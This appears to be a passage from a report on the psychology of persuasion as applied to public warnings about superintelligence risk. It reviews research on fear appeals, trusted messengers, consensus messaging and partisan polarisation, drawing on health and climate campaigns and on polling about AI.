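| Low threat, low efficacy | A student thinks cancer is for old people and doubts they could quit. They ignore the warning. | A listener thinks it's science fiction and that politicians don't read letters. They forget about it. |
| Low threat, high efficacy | An occasional smoker could easily quit but sees no reason to. | A regular voter knows how to contact Congress and writes about the rent. |
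| High threat, high efficacy | A smoker with a bad cough learns that patches help and gets some. | A listener thinks a law would reduce the danger and that enough letters could get it passed. They write one. |
| High threat, low efficacy | After four failed attempts to quit, a smoker recalls an uncle who smoked until he was 90. | A listener thinks nobody can stop the companies. They decide the experts are exaggerating, or change the subject. |

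The last row may describe many Americans. In Jain's 2026 poll, a quarter of registered voters expected AI to drive humanity extinct but did not name it as a top issue. Some of them may have concluded that nothing would help, but the poll can't distinguish them from people who had never thought about the subject before being asked.

Giving up also isn't always a psychological defense. A voter loses very little by ignoring a danger that one vote can't change, unlike a smoker who denies a risk that may kill them.

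### Two reviews that seem to disagree

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended, so the average person who saw it would be further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

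Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. The second effect is smaller but still positive, which counts against the common advice, found in ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. A warning about extinction is already frightening enough, so a campaigner probably gains nothing by making it more gruesome.

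Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a harsher conclusion from just six studies. Threat and efficacy each changed behavior only when the other was high, with effects of 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy. Ruiter, Kessels, Peters and Kok (2014) then argued in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* that the experimental evidence counts against using threatening health information at all.

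The two reviews disagree largely because they had different rules about which studies to include. Peters and colleagues included only studies that measured behavior and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that some participants got a strong threat with a weak remedy. That is the right design for testing Witte's model, but few researchers had used it, and six studies can't rule out a modest effect of threat when efficacy is low.

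Tannenbaum and colleagues required only that studies vary how frightening the message was, and they accepted attitudes and intentions as well as behavior. This gave them about 40 times as many samples. But many people who intend to do something, such as quit smoking, don't do it. Studies that included an efficacy statement may also have differed from the others in a way that explains the gap between 0.43 and 0.21.

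The two results may be compatible, because a message can leave out the remedy when the audience already believes that it works and that they can carry it out. Most people, for example, know that seat belts work and how to fasten one. If a threat had an effect of 0.31 on people who believe in the remedy and none on anyone else, a message that never mentions the remedy would have an average effect of about 0.21 on an audience where two thirds believe in it. That matches the larger review, though partly by luck, since the two figures measure different outcomes. But few people know what would make superintelligence safer, so a warning that leaves out the remedy could easily have an effect smaller than 0.21.

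Individual experiments differ on whether a threat works better when the message also builds up efficacy. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella on antismoking messages, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, a stronger threat raised intentions by 0.81 when the message also built up efficacy and had no effect (−0.01) when it didn't. In a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the threat had its largest effect, 1.42, on women who had read nothing about efficacy, but that comparison included only 40 women, so the figure is very imprecise.

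*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two parts of efficacy separately in 158 comparisons. Fear appeals worked better when they included information that the response was effective. Information that people could carry it out (self-efficacy) made no clear difference. The second finding is less secure, because only one of the experiments that varied efficacy varied self-efficacy by itself. The review also isn't independent of the earlier one, since Albarracín worked on both and they share many studies.

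The effect of fear also depended on the subject. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, it was 0.55 for cancer and 0.06 for the environment. One plausible reason is that a person can get screened for cancer but can't clean up a river alone. The environmental figure comes from 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for a category that combined the environment with social issues, so the true effect for the environment could be higher.

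People who are already worried may be hard to frighten further. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* tested this by giving about 370 people either a more or a less threatening article about Covid. The more threatening article made Covid seem slightly more dangerous, but the two groups' intentions to follow the health advice were almost identical, at 58.0 and 58.1. The researchers also tried, but failed, to strengthen people's belief that the measures worked, so the experiment can't show whether a convincing remedy would have helped.

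### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change resembles superintelligence more than smoking does, because no household can protect itself by cutting its own emissions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the 63-country experiment that included letters to a future generation. It also tested a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a passage of literature.

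The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also measured effort by letting people search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations of digits, and paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

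Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloom may have made people feel helpless, because planting one tree looks pointless beside a global catastrophe. Another possible explanation is that people ran out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the tree task came last. One of them was the letter, in which people told a child what they were doing for the planet, which isn't an especially gloomy exercise. But the length of the interventions can't explain everything, because some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

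In the sharing result, people agreed to share a tip about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions from food, not the gloomy message. This suggests that alarmed people will pass on something practical, so an AI campaign might do well to follow a warning with a short post about a bill and how to support it. Sharing the gloomy message would be riskier, because it could reach doubters, whom it puts off.

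### Hope, anger and guilt

Sorting numbers to get trees planted has little in common with politics. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) measured political acts directly in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 interventions about climate change or to a control group. Participants could then take actions such as signing a petition, donating, or writing a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative. In the control group, 41% wrote a letter.

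The most consistently effective intervention described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's work on a major climate law, and told people that taking action would make them happier and bring them closer to others. It raised political advocacy by 6 percentage points and public advocacy, which included sharing a video or committing to attend a march, by 10 points. A message about keeping America's natural treasures pure and sacred did about as well, and had positive effects even among Republicans.

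Other interventions used anger, guilt, or fear combined with a remedy. One told people that 57% of Americans were angry about their country's inaction. A second stressed America's responsibility for its past emissions, and a third paired a story about protesters who won a ban on dirty fuel with one about a self-interested senator. None of these ranked in the top two for public, political or financial advocacy. The anger message seemed to increase financial advocacy, but the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

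These results favor collective efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve something together. But they don't cleanly compare emotions, because each intervention combined several elements. The best one promised both success and happiness, and nobody knows which promise had more effect.

Anger has a better record than anxiety in research on elections. In 2011 the political scientist Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found that making people angry about politics increased their willingness to take part more than making them anxious did. People need someone to blame to feel angry, and AI companies are an obvious target, since some of their leaders have called the technology dangerous. Guilt seems less likely to help, because most people have done nothing to bring superintelligence closer.

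Hope can also make people complacent. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that messages about progress in cutting emissions left people less distressed and less motivated to act. Telling people that brilliant researchers are working on AI safety may have the same effect. Hope seems more useful when it depends on the audience's own effort, as in the stories about successful climate campaigns.

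### When the only remedies are political

Smokers can lower their own risk by quitting. In a study that followed British doctors for 50 years, those who stopped at 40 gained about nine years of life on average. People can't protect themselves from superintelligence by changing a private habit, such as using chatbots. They can vote, write to their representatives, donate or join a campaign, but these actions work only if many others do the same.

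Most people can write a letter, so self-efficacy shouldn't be the main obstacle. Response efficacy is harder, because it requires people to believe both that public pressure could get a policy adopted and that the policy would reduce the danger:

expected benefit = chance of adoption × reduction in risk if adopted

Suppose a law requiring safety testing has a 50% chance of passing and would cut the risk by 10%, while an international halt has a 5% chance of happening and would cut the risk by 90%. The expected reductions are almost the same, at 5% and 4.5%. But a listener may think that the law is too weak for a threat of extinction, which was Soares's complaint about SB 1047, and that the halt will never happen.

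A more frightening warning makes a modest law look even more inadequate. Campaigners can't honestly promise that a policy will work, since nobody has tested one on a superintelligence, but they can explain how it is supposed to work and describe comparable campaigns that succeeded. They can also ask for a single, specific act. In the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals that recommended a single act had an effect size of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated one. The studies differed in other ways too, but asking people to call about a named bill still seems a better first request than asking them to become activists.

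A remedy might make a warning easier to accept. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes an experiment in which young people saw warnings that combined high or low threat with high or low efficacy. Only the warning high in both made e-cigarettes seem significantly more threatening. That result barely reached statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence.

No AI experiment appears to have compared the same warning with and without a remedy. Everyone Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard heard the same talk, and Battiston and colleagues always showed their prediction of job losses with the promise to protect workers.

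The "Doomsday" articles that Hou and colleagues gave to one group left readers with a gloomier view of AI and less faith in safety testing. Testing is one of the main remedies that campaigners propose, so the articles seem to have raised the perceived threat and, perhaps by accident, lowered response efficacy. In Witte's model, that combination leads to denial. The researchers studied people's views of AI, so their results can't show whether these readers later avoided the subject or acted on it.

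A direct test would need four groups. Half the participants would read a warning about superintelligence, and half would read something unrelated. Within each half, some would also read about a specific bill and how it would reduce the danger. Everyone would then have the same chance to write to their representative. If the warning raised letter-writing by 4 percentage points among people who had read about the bill and not at all among the rest, the result would match what Peters and colleagues found for health. If it raised letter-writing by 4 points among those who had read about the bill and 2 points among the rest, the result would be closer to what Tannenbaum and colleagues found, and a warning would be worth giving even before campaigners had agreed on a bill.

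## Whom people believe

People who avoid technology news have no way to check whether a superintelligence could escape control, or whether a testing law would prevent that. They have to decide whether to trust the person making these claims.

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on several disputed questions, including whether anyone could soon build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on the submarine article, and others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across all the articles, about three times as many students moved toward the author's view when the source was credible, even though the text was the same.

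Hovland and his colleagues divided credibility into expertise, meaning the speaker is in a position to know, and honesty, meaning the speaker will report what they know. Later researchers added shared identity, the listener's sense that the speaker belongs to their group or shares their values. A speaker can have one of these without the others. The head of an AI company may know far more about the technology than the audience, but may also have a fortune that depends on what the audience thinks of it. A mother whose son died after long conversations with a chatbot has no product to sell, but she may not know how the chatbot works.

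### Why the source can outweigh the argument

According to dual-process theories of persuasion, people weigh arguments carefully when a subject matters to them and they have time to think. Otherwise they rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this on 145 students, who heard arguments for making seniors pass a comprehensive exam. Half thought the exam would start the next year, and half thought it would start in ten years. Each student heard either strong or weak arguments, which the researchers credited either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a high school class.

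Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left before it began responded mainly to the source. Superintelligence probably seems to many people like an exam that somebody else will take in ten years, so who gives a warning may affect them more than the reasoning in it. A 2010 review by Tarcan Kumkale and colleagues supports this, finding that a source's credibility matters more when people have no existing opinion on the subject.

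Attempts to replicate the theory's findings have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to reproduce the related finding that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. A later test with a better procedure and 1,219 participants at nine sites did reproduce it, but the effect was much smaller than before. Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson pointed out that experiments usually give people a short, simple fact about the source and then a long set of arguments. They argued that inattentive people use whatever is easy to take in, including an argument if it is brief enough.

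Some people who pay little attention to technology may trust nobody on AI safety, while others seem to trust companies as much as universities. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on the subject. One in five trusted nobody, as did 35% of those who had never used AI. The 15% who did worst on a quiz about AI's current abilities trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. These groups overlap, since 29% of the low scorers had never used AI.

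### Warnings from the people who build it

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports slightly more trust in a Morning Consult poll from May, in which 13% trusted the chief executives "a lot" to make decisions about AI and 34% did not trust them at all.

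The public as a whole trusts their member of Congress over an AI executive on how to regulate AI, by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. But the 18% of adults who use AI several times a day trust the executive's judgment more, by 44% to 34%. Campaigners and technology workers who use AI all day may therefore overestimate how much an executive's name impresses everyone else.

Distrust of AI companies could make their warnings less persuasive or more so. Someone who thinks executives will say anything to sell their products may dismiss a warning as another sales pitch, or may reason that the danger must be real if even the companies admit it.

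Several critics see AI companies' warnings about their own technology as a sales pitch. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls the practice "criti-hype", because companies advertise the power of their technology by criticizing it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the more careful argument that a warning can be true and sincere and still help to sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock offerings, and a technology that could end civilization sounds powerful enough to justify the price.

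People will listen to a speaker they distrust if the speaker seems to be arguing against self-interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read arguments about prosecutors' powers, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker prosecutors, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

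A September 2026 Politico poll suggests that most people don't see the companies' warnings as a trick. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. If the Quinnipiac and Politico polls describe the same public, at least 48% of adults distrust AI leaders but don't call their warnings a stunt (74% minus 26%). They may not all find the warnings convincing, since some may have no opinion on the leaders' motives.

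Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a belief, helps to separate sincerity from persuasiveness:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. This figure and those below are invented.

| Speaker, as the listener sees them | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterward |
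|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who benefits from sounding powerful | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| Honest person with no special knowledge | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Insider who pays a price for speaking | 30% | 5% | 40% |

An executive's warning barely changes a listener's estimate of the risk, even if the executive is sincere, because the listener expects the warning whether or not the danger is real. An insider's warning changes the estimate a lot because insiders rarely speak up without good reason. So Serazio only needs to show that listeners think a company would issue the same warning about a harmless product, not that anyone is lying.

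Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and describes ads in which AI organizes book clubs, writes children's fan letters and helps with eulogies. If talk of extinction sold chatbots, the companies would presumably put some of it in their ads. Marx could reply that the warnings are for investors. But AI leaders have also asked for things that could cost their companies money. Landymore notes that in September Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on American AI companies to slow development together, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. A skeptic can still suspect that a joint slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead.

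Among the people Engagious brought together in July 2026, liberals found warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A campaign that quotes executives could present their words as an admission instead of expert advice, as antismoking campaigns did with tobacco companies' internal documents. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated that the "truth" campaign, which told American teenagers how those companies had misled them, may have caused about 22% of the fall in teenage smoking between 1999 and 2002. They compared media markets that received different amounts of the advertising, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the estimated effect.

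### Scientists and people who resign

Independent scientists were the most trusted group in the Morning Consult poll. Fifty-four percent of adults trusted them at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% who trusted the general public, 41% who trusted state governments and 36% who trusted Congress. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 69% chose AI researchers or international bodies among their most trusted sources on AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but Morning Consult found a similar order of trust without the institute's involvement.

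The word "independent" probably matters. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compared how American adults see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists were rated lowest, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences. Views of them were also less political than views of climate scientists. A scientist who warns about AI confirms what these people already suspect, so the low rating may weaken a warning less than it would weaken a promise that everything is under control.

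Another difficulty is that there are respected scientists on both sides. When a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risks. Karanam, a member of the team, uses the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* to argue that most aren't preoccupied with that threat. But the survey dates from summer 2024, before "the advent of reasoning models" (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025). The question was also open-ended, and researchers, like voters, can consider a danger real without naming it first. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the risk directly in 2023, many took it seriously.

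Trippenbach and colleagues argue that there is little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures have raised public interest, despite the coverage they get. They were writing before September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hopkins (2026) reported in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that the post had 104 million views by the next day. A view on X can mean that someone scrolled past, so the count is weak evidence of how many people took it in. The Politico poll followed about a week later, but a single poll can't show whether Coxon changed anyone's mind.

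People who resign over a danger give something up, which is good evidence that they mean what they say. It's weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere people can be wrong about the future. Jones complains that Coxon gave few details of how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance at 10% over roughly the next decade. His agreement supports Coxon's account of what people inside the company believe, but critics who see the industry's warnings as advertising have less reason to trust him because he still works there.

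### Parents, doctors, clergy and celebrities

Parents whose children died after using chatbots have sued AI companies and testified before the US Senate. They are hard to accuse of hype. No experiment shows how much they change opinion on AI, though searches for "AI regulation" rose when the press reported such deaths. The closest precedent is probably Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which Candace Lightner founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. In 1984, Congress pressured states to raise the drinking age to 21, though the group was only one of several influences.

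Lightner knew what a drunk driver could do because one had killed her daughter. A parent who has lost a child to a chatbot speaks with the same authority about chatbots, but not about superintelligence. Asking that parent to warn about extinction would stretch their credibility, and it would be unkind if they only wanted to talk about their child.

There is more evidence for using doctors as messengers. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, Emily Breza, Marcella Alsan and colleagues showed Facebook users short videos in which doctors and nurses asked them to stay home. They randomly assigned 820 counties to heavy or light advertising. Holiday travel fell by about one percentage point more in the counties with heavy advertising, and Covid infections were later 3.5% lower in the areas where the videos ran. Since only medical staff gave the message, the experiment doesn't show that they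 were more persuasive than other people would have been.

In an earlier experiment in Oakland, California, Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani randomly assigned more than 600 Black men to a Black or a non-Black male doctor for a free checkup. When the men had seen only a photograph of their doctor, both groups chose about the same number of tests and vaccinations. After meeting him, those with a Black doctor were about 20 percentage points more likely to agree to a diabetes test and 26 points more likely to agree to a cholesterol test. Better communication seems to explain much of the difference, since the men told Black doctors more about their other health problems.

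If a photograph of someone similar had no effect, a campaign may gain little from choosing spokespeople who look like its audience unless they also have real conversations with it. Doctors also know less about superintelligence than about cholesterol. In the Morning Consult poll, 63% would trust a doctor over AI and 16% would trust AI over a doctor, but the poll did not measure whether people would accept a doctor's opinion about AI.

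In a Gallup poll published in January 2025, 30% of Americans rated the honesty of clergy as high or very high, compared with 76% for nurses and 53% for doctors. But the poll asked about clergy as a group, so it doesn't measure how much people trust their own priest or pastor, whom they may have known for twenty years. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. This gives priests a reason to raise the subject with people who would never click on a video about it.

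Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, is a rough guide to what might follow. In an experiment with about 1,200 Americans, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues showed some of them a picture of Francis before asking about climate change. Those who saw it were more likely to consider climate change a moral issue. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed people before and after the encyclical and found no general rise in concern. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it tended to find the pope less credible on climate. AI has divided Americans less than climate change has, so Leo may have an easier time, but Catholics who disagree with him could also come to find him less credible on AI.

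Vivi Alatas and colleagues ran an experiment that separated the effect of celebrities' fame from the effect of their reach. They persuaded 46 Indonesian celebrities and organizations, with 7.8 million followers between them, to let the researchers post messages about vaccination from their Twitter accounts at random times. Users were much more likely to pass on a message if they could see that a celebrity had written it than if the celebrity had forwarded an ordinary person's words. Naming a medical source in the message made people less likely to share it. There was only suggestive evidence that the messages changed beliefs.

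Celebrities can also prompt people who have less need to act. After Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 about having a preventive double mastectomy, genetic testing for breast cancer risk rose by 64% within three weeks. Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena found that the share of tested women who then had a mastectomy fell, probably because many of the new patients were at lower risk. Jolie's readers could also ask a doctor for a test, whereas a singer who signs a statement on superintelligence has no equivalent to recommend.

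### People the audience already knows

Climate campaigners have tested in the field whether speakers who share an audience's identity can persuade it. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) spent a month showing Republicans online videos about climate change in two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd and Georgia's 7th. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and an evangelical climate scientist. Surveys of 1,600 people indicated that the campaign raised Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points.

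That is a good result for a month of advertising on a subject most people had made up their minds about long before. But the videos used both arguments and speakers chosen to appeal to Republicans, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from speakers such as the general. A liberal professor reading the same script might have done nearly as well, though that seems unlikely.

Television weather presenters have no obvious ideology to share, but viewers see them every evening. In 2010 Jim Gandy, a presenter in Columbia, South Carolina, began adding short segments on climate change to his forecasts. After a year, viewers of his station understood climate change better than viewers of rival stations. The two groups might have differed anyway, since Gandy's viewers had chosen to watch him. The program, Climate Matters, later supplied hundreds of presenters with graphics and local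 data.

Irina Feygina and colleagues dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 1,200 local news viewers in Chicago and Miami to watch either three climate reports or three ordinary weather reports. A well-known presenter from the viewer's own city gave both kinds. After less than six minutes, those who saw the climate reports were more likely to think that climate change was happening, that people were causing it and that it was harming their community. Again, only the content differed, so the experiment shows that a familiar presenter can deliver the message but doesn't rule out that a stranger could too.

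Weather presenters reach people who don't seek out news about technology, and they could easily bring up climate change because the weather was already their subject. AI has no equivalent of the daily forecast, but a local consumer reporter who covers scams, or a pastor who has noticed what teenagers do with chatbots, might be able to bring up AI risk in a similar way.

Some people who worry about AI risk think the movement's most visible speakers are too white, male and technical, and that this leads others to conclude the subject isn't for them. If this effect were large, women should worry less about AI than men, but in the Pulse survey they worried more. Women may have other reasons to worry that hide the effect, so a broader set of speakers is still worth trying.

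### Experiments that change only the speaker

Very few studies have given people the same message about AI from different speakers, and none seems to have used a warning about extinction. In the clearest example, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, read about its environmental harms, or read nothing. The researchers credited each text to either a scientist or a news outlet.

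On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about costs made people's view of AI's environmental effect 28 points more negative when it came from a scientist and 30 points when it came from the news. Of the many outcomes measured, the source clearly affected only whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the content of the message mattered regardless of who delivered it.

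These results are evidence against the idea that the source matters more than the argument, but the two sources were very similar. The journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so the facts came from scientists in both versions. The difference might be much larger between a scientist and an AI executive, or between a stranger and the reader's own doctor.

Other research on AI changes the words along with the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gave AI experts a randomly chosen passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a *WIRED* journalist. If Russell's readers became more worried, the cause could be his reputation or his argument. Engagious's research has the same problem, since it replaced the executives' warnings with a story about an escaped AI model that most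 participants had never heard of. Conservatives may have responded to the new evidence rather than to Musk's absence.

### When scientists agree and when they don't

A campaign can also use consensus messaging, which tells people what share of experts agree on something instead of relying on one speaker. For example, 97% of climate scientists say humans are causing climate change. In the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed, people who learn about this agreement first correct their estimate of it, then become more likely to believe in human-caused climate change and worry about it, and then to support action.

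Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the 97% message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. A second version added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The first message had these effects, compared with no consensus message:

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
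| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | no direct effect |

People learned the number, but at most about a fifth of that change carried over to their beliefs (0.10 ÷ 0.47), and about a tenth to their worry. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference. The messages worked better for people who were new to them and for those who distrusted climate scientists, which is encouraging for reaching an inattentive audience.

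Expert consensus can have more effect when it bears on a personal decision. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that 90% of Czech doctors trusted the Covid vaccines, while the public most often guessed 50%. Telling a random group of people the true figure, which they could act on by making one appointment, raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the difference was still there nine months later.

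Campaigners can't honestly say that 97% of AI researchers expect extinction, and saying that researchers disagree may weaken the case for action. In a survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. But disagreement about a 5% chance of extinction isn't a reason to relax. Few people would board a plane if its engineers disagreed about whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 10%. Campaigners could use this comparison to explain the disagreement instead of hiding it.

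Telling people what AI researchers estimate might even reassure them. Climate scientists can raise concern by correcting the public because people underestimate how much the scientists agree. Two thirds of Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and some of them may assume that most experts expect it to. Learning that the median researcher in 2023 put the chance at 5% could make them less worried, but it could increase the worry of someone who thought every expert dismissed the idea. A campaign would need to find out what people think AI researchers believe before giving them the figure.

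Researchers agree more about what to do than about the probability of extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about 70% thought AI safety research should get more priority than it does. That is still well short of 97%, but the audience can accept it without deciding which expert's probability is right.

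## Party cues and opposing campaigns

A party cue is a signal from political leaders to their supporters about which side of an issue to take. Voters who can't follow AI researchers' arguments can still find out what their own party's leaders think. On an unfamiliar subject like superintelligence, a cue saves people a lot of work, but it can also turn half the country against a warning they might otherwise have accepted.

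### How an issue acquires sides

Most new issues are not partisan at first. Then prominent politicians take positions, reporters describe those positions as Democratic or Republican, and supporters who follow politics adopt their party's view. People who pay less attention follow later, if at all. In the 1970s, for example, Republican voters were slightly more likely than Democratic voters to support abortion rights. The political scientist Greg Adams found that the parties' members of Congress moved apart on abortion first and voters followed slowly.

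Inattentive people are slow to follow party cues because they rarely hear them. When they do hear one, they are quick to accept it, as Zaller's model would predict. In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and told others that he supported a conservative one on the same subject. Republicans tended to move in whichever direction they thought Trump favored, and those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so. Everyone in the experiment received the cue, which doesn't happen in ordinary life. A Republican who has never heard what Trump thinks of AI could change their mind after one news clip.

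### How climate change divided Americans

In 1997, Gallup found that about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Most of the gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced.

Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle (2017) studied why Americans' concern about climate change rose and fell between 2001 and 2013. They combined many polls into one measure of concern per quarter and compared it with several possible causes. Concern rose with news coverage, which depended largely on the actions of political leaders and on the economy. Extreme weather had no clear effect, and new scientific information had little. But 52 quarters is a small sample for separating the effects of so many causes, and leaders also speak up because voters are already worried.

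Republican voters may have lost their concern mainly because they came to see it as the Democrats' position. A popular explanation for the party gap is that industry-funded skeptics and Republican leaders talked them out of it, but when Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula checked this against more than 8,000 news stories, they found that organized skeptics appeared fairly rarely. Politicians appeared increasingly often, and Democrats had a frequent and consistent message, while Republicans said less and for years disagreed among themselves. Merkley and Stecula later found that Republican skepticism tended to grow after Democrats featured in the coverage.

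Their research doesn't rule out that the skeptics influenced Republican politicians in private. But it should worry anyone who hopes that a famous Democrat will champion AI safety, since the publicity could reduce support among Republicans even if no Republican leader objects.

### Protecting an identity or trusting a source

The law professor Dan Kahan thinks people often adopt their group's view to protect their place in the group. For example, one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but they may lose friends if their group disagrees with it. They therefore have more reason to agree with the people around them than to get the facts right.

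Kahan and colleagues tested this on about 1,100 Americans. Some saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream for rashes. The rash improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream (75%) and in 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%), so patients did better without it, though the larger count can make the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually interpreted the skin cream results correctly. On handguns, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. If Kahan is right, teaching people about a divisive subject may mostly help them defend their side.

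Critics argue that someone who already has reasons to think gun bans work will naturally double-check a table that suggests otherwise, as a nurse would retake a strange temperature reading. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that experiments like Kahan's can't easily separate loyalty to a group from these earlier beliefs. James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argued that people may weigh evidence about climate change honestly but trust different sources. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no sign in a large representative sample of Americans that people who are good with numbers reason in a more partisan way.

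The critics seem to me more convincing, and their view is more hopeful for campaigners, because if the problem is trust, a credible source can still change minds after people have taken sides on an issue. The climate videos with conservative speakers, which moved Republicans by several points, fit that view. They could also fit Kahan's, because a general can make a belief feel acceptable to his own side.

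### Early signs of a gap on AI

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the shares were 61% and 44%. Almost the whole gap comes from liberals becoming more worried, much as Democrats did about the climate. The difference between liberals and conservatives shifted by 20 points in about three years, while the climate gap took more than a decade to grow by roughly 30.

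YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a gap by party. In its September 18–21 survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans isn't evidence that the divide grew after the earlier survey, which used a different question and grouped people by ideology instead of party.

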